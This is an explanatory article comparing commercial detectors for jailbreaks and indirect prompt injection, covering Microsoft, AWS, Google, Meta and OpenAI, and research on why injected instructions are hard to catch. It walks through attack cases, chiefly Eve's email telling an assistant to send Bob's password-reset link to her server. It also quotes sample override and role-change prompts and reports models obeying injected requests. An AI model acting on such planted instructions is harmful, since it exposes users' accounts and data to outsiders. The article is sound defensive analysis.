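# Detecting direct jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection in deployed AI applications

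## The two attacks and what a detector has to decide

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text in reply. Developers use LLMs to build applications such as customer-service chatbots, search assistants, email summarisers, and agents, which can also call tools like search or a command line. All of these take instructions in ordinary language, so anyone who can get text to the model can try to steer it. A user can type a *direct jailbreak*, a prompt meant to make the model break its safety training or the developer's rules. An outsider can use *indirect prompt injection*, placing instructions in an email, document or web page that the application reads, so that the model obeys them as if the user had given them. Microsoft and other companies offer developers *detectors*, classifiers that label a text as an attack or not before the model acts on it. Microsoft's service,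 Prompt Shields, checks the user's message and outside documents separately.

### One input from several sources

The model in an AI application receives text from several sources. The developer writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions on what the model should do and refuse. The application adds the user's message and any web page, email or tool reply that the task involves. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a web page. The software joins the page to the user's request and gives the model the combined text.

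The model reads the result as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. In Ho's *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* (2024), Ken Archer, a product manager at Microsoft, traces prompt attacks to this design, which leaves models unable to reliably tell a user's instructions from the material they are supposed to work on.

Databases once had a similar problem. A carelessly written web form pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands, and prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) hoped for an equivalent in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3, an early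 OpenAI model, already had two such slots, but injection through the data slot still worked. In April 2023 Willison added a note that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

### Bob, Eve and the email assistant

*Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) gives Microsoft's standard illustration of indirect prompt injection. Bob uses an assistant that can read his email but cannot write any. When he asks for a summary of an email, the application fetches it and pastes it into a prompt template that asks for a summary of at most 50 words. Eve sends Bob a long, ordinary-looking email. Near the bottom, she tells the assistant to find a password-reset message in Bob's mailbox, send the reset link to a server she controls, and not mention it.

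The model's input now contains the developer's instruction, an email, and what looks like a further instruction. Nothing in the text shows that the last part came from Eve. If the model complies, she can take over one of Bob's accounts, even though Bob only asked for a summary. The assistant's inability to write email does not protect him, because in the example it can still contact an outside server.

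Suppose instead that Bob is the attacker. He tells the same assistant to play a character that has no rules, hoping to make it produce abusive text or reveal its system prompt. Neither Eve nor anyone else has tampered with his mailbox. He is trying to get around the developer's rules, or the model maker's training that taught the model to refuse certain requests.

| | Direct jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
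|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | A third party |
| Entry point | The user's message | Outside text: an email, document, web page or tool response |
| Victim | The developer, and anyone harmed by what the user obtains | Usually the user, whose data and permissions the application holds |
| Aim | Make the model ignore its system prompt or safety training | Make the model carry out the third party's instructions |

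The two attacks therefore differ in the harm they can do. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service bot after customers found that it would swear on request. The Economist, which Willison (2025) quotes on the case in *Why AI systems might never be secure*, called the abuse annoying rather than costly. A jailbreak can do more harm if the model gives the user dangerous information that they could not have found elsewhere. The damage from an injection depends on what the application can access. Microsoft's list includes the theft of a user's documents or conversation history, phishing links sent to colleagues from the user's own account, and commands run with the user's permissions. Many injections do not harm security, and Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it does.

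An attack's entry point usually indicates who the attacker is, but not always. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers who trick people into pasting a malicious prompt into a chatbot. The prompt arrives in the user's message, where a detector would look for jailbreaks, but the user is the victim. A service that classifies attacks by entry point will misclassify this one, even if it detects it.

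### Where the names come from

Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. He stressed in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025) that he named the flaw but did not discover it. He was writing about examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before, in which a line of typed text made GPT-3 abandon a translation task. The attacker in those first examples was whoever typed the text to be translated.

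In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues pointed out that earlier work had assumed a malicious user was prompting the model directly. They showed that someone with no access to the application could plant text where the application was likely to retrieve it, and they coined the term "indirect prompt injection" for this. They tried their attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. They explained that an attacker can wait for a search to turn up a prepared web page or email the text directly to the target. They also warned that injected prompts could spread like a computer worm through assistants that both read and send email.

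"Jailbreak" is older. Ho traces it to smartphone owners who broke their phones out of the manufacturer's restrictions. Microsoft adopted the word for its first detector, Jailbreak Risk Detection, which it released as a public preview on 15 November 2023. Han (2023), in *Azure AI Content Safety announces new features for generative AI scenarios*, lists the four classes of attack that it recognised:

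- attempts to change the system's rules
- mock conversations embedded in a single message
- role-play as a character without limits
- encoded text

On 28 March 2024 Microsoft renamed this detector "Prompt Shield for jailbreak attacks", added a detector for indirect attacks, and announced the pair as Prompt Shields.

This history helps explain why people use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" in conflicting ways. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying one when they mean the other. He defines prompt injection as an attack through the untrusted text in an application that concatenates trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself. Writers who follow this distinction call a user's attempt to override the system prompt "direct prompt injection" and keep "jailbreak"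 for attacks on safety training.

Microsoft's *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) equates a jailbreak with a "User Prompt Injection Attack" and uses both names for attacks on the system prompt and on safety training. Microsoft now calls a jailbreak a "user prompt attack" and indirect injection a "document attack" or "cross-prompt injection attack" (XPIA). According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, both OWASP, which publishes a widely used list of software risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

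Willison's distinction better explains why an attack works, but Microsoft's broad sense of "jailbreak" is more practical for detection. A detector that reads the user's message has to catch both kinds of attempt, and, as Willison himself notes, many applications keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt. Buyers still need to distinguish attacks by users from attacks by outsiders. Willison warns that a product sold as "prompt injection detection" may have been trained only on jailbreaks, in which case it could stop a user who is trying to get a dangerous recipe from the model but let through an email that asks for the latest sales figures.

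### What the detector has to decide

For a user's message, the detector has to decide whether the user is trying to get the model to break its rules, and much of the evidence is in the wording. For a document, it has to decide whether the text contains a command that does not belong there, and the wording may not be enough to tell. Zarfati gives the example of a plain request to find recent important emails and forward them to some address. This is an ordinary request when it comes from the user, but an attack when it appears in a stranger's email. A service therefore needs to know where each piece of text came from. For the same reason, Zarfati's list of indirect attacks includes all the jailbreak classes plus any "out of place" command. This is also part of why injected text is harder to recognise.

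Some texts are hard to label even when their origin is known. In June 2024 Willison described a chatbot that had retrieved passages from the manual for one of his programs. The manual included a sample prompt for making a model pretend to be a witty gerbil, and when a user asked the chatbot about the meaning of life, it answered as a gerbil. The prompt was not written as an attack, but it did change the model's behavior. Whoever builds a test set has to decide whether to label such text by its author's intent or by its effect on the model, and the choice affects detectors' scores.

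### Counting hits and false alarms

Many detectors score each text and classify it as an attack if the score is above a *threshold*. In an invented example, 10,000 emails pass through a detector, and 100 of them contain injected instructions.

| Emails | Number | Flagged at threshold 0.8 | Flagged at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With injected instructions | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 99 | 495 |

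The *detection rate*, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80% at the higher threshold and 95% at the lower. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 1% and 5%. Lowering the threshold catches 15 more attacks but also flags 396 more harmless emails. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold, because a detector that flagged every email would catch every attack.

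The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are, as well as on both rates. At the lower threshold the detector raises 590 alarms, and only 95 of them, about one in six, are for actual attacks. If only 10 of the 10,000 emails were attacks and both rates stayed the same, roughly one alarm in fifty would be real. Because most mail is harmless, a false alarm rate that looks small on a balanced test set can make a detector unusable in an inbox.

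Developers do not always get to choose the threshold. In Han's sample from 2023, the service returned only a yes-or-no verdict.

### Probabilistic and deterministic defence

Microsoft sorts its defences by the kind of assurance they give. A *probabilistic defence* makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some attacks. Examples are Prompt Shields and Spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions. A *deterministic defence* rules out a given attack by design, whatever the model outputs. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but describes deterministic detection of injections as an open research problem.

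A probabilistic defence is less reliable against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose Eve sends Bob twenty differently worded emails, and the detector has a 95% chance of catching each one, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the detector had a 99% chance of catching each email, she would need to send a hundred for about the same odds. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and an email that passes the detector still has to change the model's behaviour. But they show why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in application security.

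A deterministic defence for Bob would not need a detector. If the application blocks every request to addresses outside a short approved list, and only the owners of the approved addresses can read what is sent to them, the reset link cannot leave by that route, however persuasive Eve's email is. Similarly, after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through the web address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route and later others like it.

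The guarantee covers only the route that the designer has closed. Blocking outgoing requests would not stop Eve from having the assistant give Bob a false summary, one of the manipulations that Greshake and colleagues describe. The designer can close off even less against jailbreaks when the harm lies in the words the model produces. The application still has to answer its user, even without access to tools and data, and defences against harmful answers mostly make them less likely without ruling them out.

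## What the vendors document about their services

A detector can only judge the text it receives, and developers largely decide what text that is through settings and markup. The vendors' manuals explain this setup well but have much less information on how many attacks the detectors catch.

### One request through Prompt Shields

Developers can call Microsoft's Prompt Shields directly through Azure AI Content Safety, a moderation service, or turn it on for a model or agent hosted on Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications.

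Suppose the developer of Bob's email assistant calls the service directly. Before anything goes to the model, the application sends Prompt Shields a request with two fields. The `userPrompt` field holds Bob's request for a summary, and the `documents` field holds a list of texts, in this case only Eve's email. In Microsoft's sample exchange, the service returns one true-or-false value for the prompt and one for each document. If it detects Eve's attack, it returns false for Bob's message and true for the email, so the application can discard the email without treating Bob as the attacker.

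Microsoft's reference table marks both fields as required. Mozilla.ai's *Azure Prompt Shields* documents a wrapper that lets developers call the service from their own code, and that wrapper requires only one of the two. The service analyses each field only if the application supplies it, so an application that leaves the document list empty gets no document check.

The service's response does not include a score, the type of attack or the location of the offending sentence. Mozilla.ai's wrapper reports a score for every detector it supports, so for this service it uses 1.0 when an attack is detected and 0.0 otherwise. Developers who get too many false alarms cannot raise the threshold, because the service does not expose one. Microsoft suggests logging detections without blocking them, reviewing which subtypes of attack cause the false alarms, and exempting trusted sources from the document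 check. Reviewing subtypes is hard because the response does not include the subtype, and exempting a trusted source is safe only if no outsider can get text into it.

After a direct call, the application decides what to do with the verdict. On Foundry, the developer chooses in advance whether to *annotate* or *block*, and each response carries two values, `detected` and `filtered`. Under "annotate", the platform reports the attack but still passes the text to the model, so a logged detection does not mean that the service blocked the attack. One of Microsoft's sample responses shows this case, with `detected` true and `filtered` false.

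### What counts as an attack

The check on the user's message looks for four classes of attack, the same four as Microsoft's first detector in 2023. The document check looks for those four and six more.

| Class | User's message | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to change the system's rules | Yes | Yes |
| Mock conversations embedded in the text | Yes | Yes |
| Role-play | Yes | Yes |
| Encoded text | Yes | Yes |
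| Manipulated content: commands to falsify, hide or push information | No | Yes |
| Access to infrastructure: commands to create backdoors or gain privileges | No | Yes |
| Information gathering: commands to access, change, delete or steal data | No | Yes |
| Availability: commands that make the model unusable or force wrong answers | No | Yes |
| Fraud: commands to cheat the user of money, passwords or information, or to act in the user's name without permission | No | Yes |
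| Malware: commands to spread malicious links or files | No | Yes |

The four shared classes describe ways of manipulating a model, while the other six describe what a command is meant to achieve. The separate fields matter most for these six. Microsoft's example of a document attack is a line that tells the assistant to announce a security breach on the company blog, but someone in the communications department might type the same sentence as a legitimate request.

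Some of the shared classes are broad enough to include harmless messages. One of Microsoft's two examples of a user attack is a request to talk only in URL encoding, the notation that web addresses use for special characters. Microsoft's definition of role-play covers text that gives the system human qualities "such as emotions, thoughts, and opinions". *Prompt Shields* lists creative-writing tools among the products the service is for, and users of those tools routinely ask for characters with emotions and opinions. Anyone who tests the service on such prompts has to decide whether a flag is a false alarm or a correct application of Microsoft's definition.

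### Marking documents in a chat prompt

A request to a chat model on Foundry is a list of messages and usually has no separate field for documents. Each message has a role, which is "system" for the developer, "user" for the user, and "assistant" for the model's earlier answers. According to Microsoft's configuration guide, the platform by default runs its checks on the latest user message. To get the document check as well, the developer has to wrap each outside text in a pair of "documents" tags inside triple quotation marks. The developer should also escape the text, replacing line breaks and other special characters with codes, so that the safety system can parse it.

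If the developer forgets the delimiter, the result depends on where the application puts the text. If it pastes Eve's email into the latest user message, the service checks the email as though Bob had written it. The service may still catch the attack if Eve uses the language of a jailbreak, but a plain command to forward some emails belongs to the information-gathering class, which the user check doesn't cover. If the email is in the system message or an earlier turn, neither check covers it by default, according to Microsoft's description. The delimiter also works in the system message, and one of Microsoft's examples puts a tagged document there.

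The interface version also matters. In the May 2026 text of the guide, Microsoft recommends version 2024-02-01 for products in use because it is the latest stable release, but tells developers who want to detect indirect attacks to use 2024-04-01-preview or later. A developer who follows only the first recommendation will not have the document check.

### Scanning an agent

An agent reads outside text during a task, after the user has sent the prompt. Microsoft lets developers place checks at four points in an agent's work. Its guardrails for agents are still in preview, as are two of the four points.

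| Point | Text at this point | Check for user attacks | Check for document attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The user's message, with any documents in it | Yes | Yes, on marked documents |
| Tool call (preview) | The action the agent proposes and the data it would send | No | No |
| Tool response (preview) | The content that the tool returns | No | Yes |
| Output | The final answer to the user | No | No |

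Developers can use the tool-call and output points to detect other things, such as hateful content. For Prompt Shields, the important addition is scanning the tool response. If Bob's assistant fetches Eve's email through a tool, the service scans everything the tool returns before the agent stores it in memory. Microsoft says the agent stops immediately if the service detects an attack. Agents have no "annotate" setting, so a false alarm on one harmless email ends the whole task.

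The scan runs only with tools that support it, and Microsoft lists eight. Three are search tools (Bing Grounding, Bing Custom Search and Azure AI Search), and two draw on a company's own files and data (Fabric Data Agent and SharePoint Grounding). The other three let the agent control a browser (Browser Automation), call other web services (OpenAPI) or run code (Azure Functions).

A developer can configure the check for an agent that uses another tool, but the check has no effect for that tool. The guardrails also cover only agents built in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service.

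Assigning a guardrail to an agent can also remove protection that the developer believes is in place. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its underlying model, but a guardrail assigned to the agent replaces the model's completely. In Microsoft's example, the model has a strict setting for violent content, while the agent has a lax one and no control on its tools, so nothing scans the tools for violence. By the same rule, if an agent's new guardrail omits the document check, the agent loses that check even if the model's guardrail includes it.

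Each scan adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. An agent that makes twenty tool calls, with a scan of every call and response, would take two to four seconds longer. Microsoft advises developers with heavy traffic to start with only the essential controls. Spotlighting, Microsoft's technique for marking outside text, is not available for agents.

### Languages and length

Microsoft trained and tested Prompt Shields in eight languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Japanese and Portuguese. It says others may work, with varying quality. Large models can process many more than eight languages, and an outsider who writes to Bob can choose any that his model can process.

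Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, in a version written while Prompt Shields was still in preview, gives the length limits for direct calls. A prompt can have up to 10,000 characters, and a request can include up to five documents totaling 10,000 characters. That is about 1,500 to 2,000 words of English, enough for most emails but not for a contract or an annual report. Text over the limit produces an error, so the developer knows about the problem. If the application passes the text to the model anyway, an attacker can avoid the check by sending text that exceeds the limit.

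Splitting a long document solves that problem but raises the chance of a false alarm. A report of 50,000 characters needs at least five requests. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags some part of a harmless report is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The split can also cut an injected instruction in half.

### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

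Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, hosts models on a platform called Bedrock and sells a set of filters for it called Guardrails. One of the filters detects "prompt attacks", which AWS divides into jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage (attempts to extract the system prompt). AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines all three as kinds of *user* prompt, so Eve's email fits none of the definitions. Its example of prompt injection is a bank customer who tells the assistant to forget its instructions and be a chef, which some writers call direct prompt injection.

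AWS asks developers to mark the user's input, whereas Microsoft asks them to mark the documents. AWS's filter needs the tags because a system prompt looks much like an attack. "You are a banking assistant" and "You are a chemistry expert" have the same form, but only the first comes from the developer. The filter therefore checks only the text inside the tags. If a developer leaves out the tags in either of the two basic calls for sending a prompt to a model, the filter does not check for prompt attacks at all. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* recommends a new random ending for the tag in every request, since a user who can predict the tag can write text that appears to fall outside it.

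In June 2026 AWS added a second interface that lets a developer run the jailbreak, injection and leakage checks independently and at any point in an agent's work, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). The interface returns scores but never blocks anything, so the developer chooses the threshold and the action. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* suggests running a check after a tool returns a result, among other points.

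The scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* describes them as a measure of how strongly the text matches the category, not how certain the classifier is, so blocking at 0.8 does not mean accepting a 20% chance of error.

The same post includes code for a sample agent that checks the user's message for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The agent checks the tool's output for violence, hate, email addresses and US social security numbers, but not for prompt attacks, although developers can now send tool responses to the injection check. A day after the new interface came out, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced checks for prompt injection at the gateway between agents and their tools, outside the agent's own code. This is closer to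 Microsoft's scan of tool responses. But AWS still defines injection in terms of user prompts, so it is unclear how well the filter recognises an instruction that a third party has put in a document.

### Google's Model Armor

Google Cloud's Model Armor screens the prompts that go into a model and the responses that come out. The *Model Armor overview* defines prompt injection and jailbreaking separately, but the service screens for both with a single filter. The developer calls one method for a user's prompt and another for a model's response, and there is no separate method for text from a stranger. Model Armor also looks for injection inside PDFs, Word files, spreadsheets and slides, but the file format doesn't show whether the user or a stranger wrote the text. A developer can pass a tool response through the same filter, again without any indication of where the text came from.

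Google gives customers more control over the threshold than Microsoft does. Google's customers can flag text at high confidence only, at medium and above, or at low and above. Google describes the risk of false alarms at these settings as very low, moderate and high, respectively, but gives no figures. Its advice on which to choose is a little inconsistent. In one passage it suggests the most sensitive setting for injection and jailbreaks, where a missed attack may be critical, but later it recommends starting at medium or high to limit false alarms. Google also recommends first running the filter in a mode that only logs detections.

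According to its documentation, Model Armor examines each prompt and response without the earlier conversation. It can therefore miss a jailbreak that a user builds up over several messages. It also does not decode text in Base64, other encodings or ciphers. Microsoft, by contrast, lists encoded text as a class of attack for both of its checks.

Length is a third limit. In June 2025, Google Cloud listed a maximum of 2,000 tokens, or about 8,000 characters, for the injection filter, though the figure may have changed since. Detection was less accurate on longer text, but the filter returned no error, so an application could receive a clean verdict on a long document with no warning that the check was less reliable.

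### Meta's Prompt Guard

Meta's Prompt Guard is a small classifier that developers download and run themselves, so they decide which texts to give it. The first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, labeled jailbreaks and injections separately, and its page gives a sample input for each. The "Jailbreak" sample tells the model to ignore its instructions and reveal the system prompt. The "Injection" sample politely asks the model to recommend one product over all others.

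Prompt Guard 2 does not distinguish injections from jailbreaks. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists "simplified binary classification" among the changes, so the new models only separate attacks from everything else, though Meta still says they detect both kinds. Meta also credits new training data and a revised training objective with reducing false alarms on text unlike the training data.

The sample for the old "Injection" label suggests why a separate label may have been hard to keep. A developer might put the same request in a system prompt, and Prompt Guard has no information about where a text came from. Flagging all such requests would raise many false alarms, while flagging only those with suspicious wording would largely duplicate the jailbreak label. Microsoft's separate fields avoid this problem by identifying where each text came from, provided that the developer fills them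 in correctly.

Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Meta trained the larger model on attacks in English and other languages. The smaller one cuts delay and computing costs by 75% but, according to Meta, prevents slightly fewer attacks. Meta recommends it to developers who have limited resources and need only English. For the first version of Prompt Guard, Meta's *Model Card* described use without further training as suitable for high-risk situations where the developer can tolerate some false alarms. For precise filtering, it recommended further training on the kind of text the application receives.

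### OpenAI's guardrails

OpenAI publishes a set of guardrails that developers can add to their applications. It separates jailbreaks from indirect prompt injection more sharply than the other vendors do, because its check for each attack tests for something different. The jailbreak check examines the conversation, including up to ten earlier turns by default, so that it can detect a user who escalates gradually.

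The other check, which OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes, looks for the effects of an attack. A language model assesses whether the agent's behaviour fits the user's request, both before each tool call and after the tool returns its result. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. If the agent looks up the weather and also tries to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient, the check stops the agent. It also flags the result if the weather tool returns the user's bank balance.

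This approach does not depend on recognising an attack by its wording. However innocently Eve phrases her request, sending a password-reset link to an outside server has nothing to do with a summary. But the check does not flag poor or partial answers, or actions that plausibly serve the user's goal. It may therefore find no mismatch if Eve only wants the assistant to give Bob a misleading summary, or if Bob asked the assistant to handle his correspondence and she wants one more email sent.

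The check is also slow. With OpenAI's default model, GPT-4.1 mini, half of the checks take longer than about 1.5 seconds, and one in twenty takes longer than 2.6 seconds. An agent would wait that long before and after every tool call. Microsoft reports that each of its scans takes a tenth of a second or less.

| Service | Separate checks for the two attacks? | How the detector learns where text came from | Tool responses | Form of the result |
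|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | Yes | The developer fills separate fields or marks documents | Yes, in preview, for eight tools | Yes or no |
| Bedrock Guardrails | No: every category describes user prompts | The developer tags the user's input or labels messages by role | Yes, through the interfaces added in June 2026 | Blocks at a chosen strength, or returns a score |
| Model Armor | No: one filter for both | The developer calls one method for prompts and another for model responses | Only if the developer submits them | Flags at a chosen confidence level |
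| Prompt Guard 2 | No: one label for both | It does not | Only if the developer submits them | Attack or not |
| OpenAI's guardrails | Yes | The check reads the conversation, the tool calls and the tool responses | Yes | A confidence score and a threshold |

### What the vendors publish on accuracy

Microsoft warns that Prompt Shields may miss some attacks and flag some legitimate prompts, and tells developers to add further layers of validation. It gives no detection rate or false alarm rate in its description of the service, its quickstart, its configuration guide or the post announcing the service's general availability. The post cites the insurer AXA as a customer, which gave its 140,000 employees a chatbot that uses the service. The executive whom Microsoft quotes talks about secure access and launching in under three months, but doesn't say how many attacks the service caught.

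Microsoft gives no accuracy figures in the November 2024 version of its *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, saying that "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy". The note discusses the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but does not mention Prompt Shields. Microsoft says customers should measure the false positive and false negative rates on their own data, and can start with 50 examples in each category.

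Microsoft is right that no single number would suit every customer, because a detector's errors depend on the kind of text it processes, and emails differ from chat messages. But this doesn't justify publishing nothing, since a vendor can describe a test set and report its detector's results on it. The suggested 50 examples are also too few to confidently distinguish a false alarm rate of 1% from one of 5%. A detector with a true rate of 5% would flag none of 50 harmless emails about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰).

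AWS's guide to the prompt-attack filter gives no error rates, and Google gives its customers only the three verbal grades. OpenAI does publish results, which show that a figure can depend heavily on the test.

In 2025, OpenAI reported testing its injection check on 1,000 agent conversations it had created for the test, half of which contained misbehaviour. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the default model caught 98.6% of the conversations with misbehaviour. By March 2026, OpenAI had replaced this test with one that looks harder. It took 1,046 conversations from AgentDojo, a public test suite with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and added 537 synthetic attacks. On the new test, the same model's detection rate at 1% false alarms was 0.0000. GPT-5 performed best, with a detection rate of 58%.

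The check still worked. The new test contains 1,486 attacks and only 97 harmless conversations, so a single false alarm puts the false alarm rate at 1.03%. To stay within 1%, the threshold has to be higher than the score of every harmless conversation. If even one of them receives the top score, no threshold can meet this limit, and the detection rate falls to zero. This probably happened to the default model and two others.

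In the same test, when the default model catches at least 95% of the attacks, 99.86% of its alarms are real. About 94% of the conversations are attacks, so even a detector that flagged everything would be right 94% of the time. The published figures imply two false alarms among the 97 harmless conversations, a false alarm rate of about 2%. With so few harmless conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from a fraction of 1% to about 7%.

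In realistic traffic, where attacks are rare, only about a third of the check's alarms would be real. If 100 of 10,000 conversations contained attacks, a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2.06% would produce 95 correct alarms and about 204 false ones. All the AgentDojo attacks also came from a single template, so the results give little evidence of how well the check detects attacks that are worded differently.

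OpenAI's test of its jailbreak check has a different weakness, because it leaves out the harmless requests most likely to cause false alarms, such as a novelist's request for a villain or a security trainer's question about jailbreaks. OpenAI drew 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks, from a pool of 31,106. The attacks came from three existing collections of jailbreaks. For the harmless half, OpenAI took prompts that a public dataset labels as neither adversarial nor harmful and had GPT-4.1 expand each into a five-turn dialogue. At a 1% false alarm rate, GPT-4.1 caught every attack, GPT-5 caught 99.7%, and GPT-5 mini caught none. The near-perfect scores show only that the check can tell obvious attacks from obviously harmless conversations.

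### What a manual can settle

Vendor documentation is most trustworthy where it admits a limit, because vendors have little reason to invent one. Microsoft lists tools that its scan does not cover, and AWS says that untagged input goes unfiltered. A developer can confirm either with a few test requests. Many failures of protection can begin with a missing delimiter or an unsupported tool, regardless of the detector's quality.

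The lists of attack classes are weaker evidence. They show what the vendor set out to detect, but a customer cannot learn from a class called "fraud" how many fraudulent emails get past. Manuals also go out of date, sometimes only in part. Microsoft's transparency note gives the content filters a limit of 1,000 characters per request, while its overview of the same service gives 10,000. AWS added its separate injection check only in June 2026, so a comparison of the services from that spring is already wrong about AWS's injection check.

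Vendors also state in their manuals who is responsible when detection fails. AWS's *Prompt injection security* makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection, just as customers who rent a database from AWS have to prevent SQL injection in their own code. But the remedy programmers have for SQL injection has no equivalent for prompt injection, so customers have to rely on a filter whose error rates the guide does not give.

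## Arguments that injected instructions are harder to detect

The vendors' figures do not show which of the two attacks their detectors miss more often. Microsoft nevertheless told developers in 2024 that indirect attacks are harder to detect. Zarfati explained that they blend in with everyday emails and messages, while jailbreaks often contain telltale phrases. Researchers have since offered further reasons, some about the detector and others about the model it protects. The two kinds are easy to confuse because a model can obey an instruction that a detector would easily catch.

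### The same words from different people

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account. Like Zarfati's request to forward important emails, it is harmless from Bob but an attack from Eve. If a detector receives only the text of this request and flags it with probability p, it misses Eve's attack with probability 1 − p and raises a false alarm on Bob's request with probability p. The two error rates always add up to 1, so a larger detector or more training data cannot lower both.

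The argument holds only for a detector that has no information about where the text came from. Prompt Guard lacks this information, but Prompt Shields gets it from its separate input fields.

Knowing where an instruction came from is not enough to detect an injection when the user wants the assistant to grant some requests from strangers. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tests such cases with 4,200 pairs of business emails written by a language model. The two emails in each pair differ in a single clause. In one, the sender claims that the user's assistant already has permission to reply. In the other, the sender says only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither email contains the usual attack wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

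Both versions of Prompt Guard failed to tell the attack emails from the harmless ones. Their AUROC scores were 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. The test excludes the wording that Prompt Guard is trained to catch, and the model that wrote the emails was prompted to make them convincing to a careful human reader, so the scores make the detectors look worse than they are. The result shows that a text-only detector can miss such emails, but not how common they are.

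In the same experiment, whether the assistant should reply depended on the user's request, whichever version of the email arrived. A reply was right if the user had asked the assistant to confirm receipt of contracts, but wrong if the user wanted only a summary. When the user wanted only a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed permission and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The false claim added only about four percentage points, so most of the unwanted replies would have happened without it.

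A detector therefore needs the user's request as well as the source. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, point out that most detectors judge the outside text alone, and they built one that does not. It also deals with another difficulty that Hines and colleagues mention, which is that an injection may be a few words in a long document. The detector labels each sentence separately, in three steps:

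1. It turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It computes an embedding of the user's request together with the whole document, computes another with the sentence removed, and subtracts. The difference measures what the sentence adds in that context.
3. A classifier uses both results to label the sentence, and the application deletes the sentences it flags.

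On three sets of agent tasks, agents with this detector completed more tasks than agents with earlier defences, suffered fewer successful attacks, or both. Its training examples were modelled on AgentDojo, one of the three sets, but another set had unfamiliar tools and goals. The other defences also differed in their training and design, so this comparison alone does not show how much of the gain came from giving the detector the request.

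Some cases stay ambiguous even with the request. Suppose Bob has asked his assistant to process travel refunds, and an email says that the department head has approved one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use a claim like this to show that the danger may lie in a false statement, with no suspicious instruction to find. They extend the argument from identical wording to such cases. Let *o* be everything the agent knows when it decides, including the results of any checks, and let π(*o*) be the probability that it acts. Suppose *o* can arise in two situations, one in which the action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has faked the evidence. Then

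P(carrying out the attack) + P(refusing the legitimate request) = π(*o*) + (1 − π(*o*)) = 1,

so at least one of the two errors has a probability of 50% or more.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the result is conditional. It does not prove that every application will face such a pair of situations, and a call to the department head would tell these two apart. It also does not establish how often such claims are false. If only one in a thousand is, an agent that believes them all will rarely be wrong, at least until attackers notice and send more false ones.

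The theorem applies to jailbreaks as well as injection. Suppose a medical chatbot gives certain dosage information only to nurses. A nurse and an impostor can type the same words, and both are users, so knowing the source of the text does not help to tell them apart. Unless the application checks credentials, this jailbreak is as hard to detect as the false approval. The argument from identical wording implies that jailbreaks are easier to detect than injections only where attackers need unusual wording to get past the model's training, as they do in many jailbreaks.

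### One stream of text

Another argument is that the model itself cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned this claim into something measurable. They treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d*, and a probe *x*, which is a short extra request. The separation score is

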